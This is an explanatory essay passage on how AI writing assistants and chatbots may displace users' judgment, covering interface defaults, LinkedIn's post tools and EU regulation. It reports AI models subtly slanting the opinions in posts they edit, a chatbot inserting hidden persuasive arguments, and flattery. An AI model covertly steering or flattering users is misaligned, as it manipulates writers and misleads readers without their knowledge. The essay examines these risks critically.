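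A company could build such preferences into a model by training it on ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program developers use to train assistants that learns to predict which replies people will like. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited it to take over a judgment, then used the preference model to select a reply. This selection hardly changed how often the chosen reply took over the judgment. So that preference model, which was built to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, neither strongly encouraged taking over judgments nor prevented it.

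### Who picks the interface

Users could in principle correct all this by changing their settings. The chatbot in the UBI experiment used a fast model by default, and participants could switch to a more capable one for harder tasks in the message bar. Only 28% used the more capable model at least once during the eight weeks. Many of the others may have had no task that needed it, but the researchers' choice of default still determined which model most participants talked to.

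People change defaults when the change saves them trouble. Most Claude Code users, for example, have at some point turned off at least some of its permission requests. This suggests that people may not use safeguards they have to turn on, since those usually add work.

ChatGPT's study mode, for example, asks questions and gives hints, much like the GPT Tutor in Turkey. But students have to select it and can leave it whenever they like, a choice the Turkish students didn't have. Public figures are hard to find on how many students choose a study mode and how many stay in it once they are stuck, so we can't assume that GPT Tutor's benefit carries over to a mode that lets students switch back to answers.

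By contrast, LinkedIn announced at the end of July that it would remove the tool that rewrote users' posts, and it added a button for reporting low-quality AI posts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, had flagged 40% of long posts on the site and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated, though other tools probably produced many of them. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), LinkedIn's investment in AI had helped its subscription and advertising revenue grow, but its writing tools had contributed to the large number of poor posts.

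LinkedIn has replaced its post enhancement tool with a proofreader for paying members. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, describes how it marks each suggested change in the draft, and the writer's own words stay unless she applies the change. Marked changes are also quicker to check than a new version of the whole post, and a writer would have a better chance of spotting that an edit had swapped "perks" and "drawbacks". It is unclear whether people read the marks or accept everything at once. LinkedIn's stated concern was also inauthentic posts, not the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in models asked to improve posts, and a model can still bias a post through a series of marked changes.

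### Whether competition favours easy acceptance

Arguably, companies will choose interfaces that displace users' judgment. They can measure acceptance, ratings and how often people return, but not the errors users miss or the reasons they never think of. Some companies also train models directly on these measures. Cursor, for example, rewards its model for accepted suggestions. Designs that make people think take time, and in several experiments people liked the most effective ones least, so a company that adds a pause before each suggestion risks losing users to one that doesn't.

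However, people often have good reasons to delegate. Someone who lets an assistant write a routine complaint has decided to focus on something else, and when errors are rare and minor, checking every line would waste her time. A company that forced all its users to reflect would also override their judgment about what deserves their time.

The evidence that competition rewards increasingly flattering or manipulative assistants is also mixed. Extra flattery did not raise ratings in Naveed and Fain's study. The hidden arguments about UBI made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. LinkedIn gave up a tool that made posting easier.

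Both arguments can be right, because they concern different problems. Users notice slow suggestions, broken code and embarrassing messages, and a company that ignores these will lose customers. The 2023 experiment found that users mostly don't notice a slant in the suggestions. A user's choice to delegate is a good reason to let an assistant write, but it can't justify an influence the user doesn't know about.

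Defaults may also make things worse for other people, such as the readers of a post, who have no say in which tool its author used. LinkedIn had a reason to listen to readers because it serves them as well as writers, and bored readers stop visiting. The maker of a keyboard or word processor hears mainly from the people who write with it, so readers' complaints are less likely to change its defaults.

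### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias and disregard or override the output. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit decisions, so the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment would be a typical case. But a developer could try to meet the awareness requirement with just a warning, and warnings have worked in some experiments and failed in others.

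The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Those for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed postponing them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

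An assistant that finishes sentences or polishes posts would normally fall outside Article 14. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose team includes legal scholars, examined the other provisions that might apply. The Act also treats AI as high-risk if its developer intends it to influence an election or how people vote, but an "improve" button isn't intended for that, whatever its effect. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, such as disinformation spreading at scale, but the researchers think this is unlikely to cover a slight change to the opinion in somebody's post.

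The Act's disclosure rule has a different gap. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception relies on human review as a safeguard, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment approved exaggerated AI paragraphs even after reviewing them.

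The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law for online platforms, comes closer. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic debate and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing could harm both, but doubt a court would agree without proof of a causal link. The UBI experiment, the best field evidence so far, makes that link harder to prove because it found only a tiny effect on attitudes. However, it tested a chatbot, not edited posts, so it can't settle the question. Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, calls this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with" in the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

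Outside checks may be more practical than proving harm. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could find it by sending the same prompts regularly and watching for changes. The audit of Grok on X worked in a similar way. The Digital Services Act also gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, although Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt how well the EU can enforce it. That right wouldn't extend to the suggestions in a phone keyboard or a word processor, because the law covers platforms and search engines.
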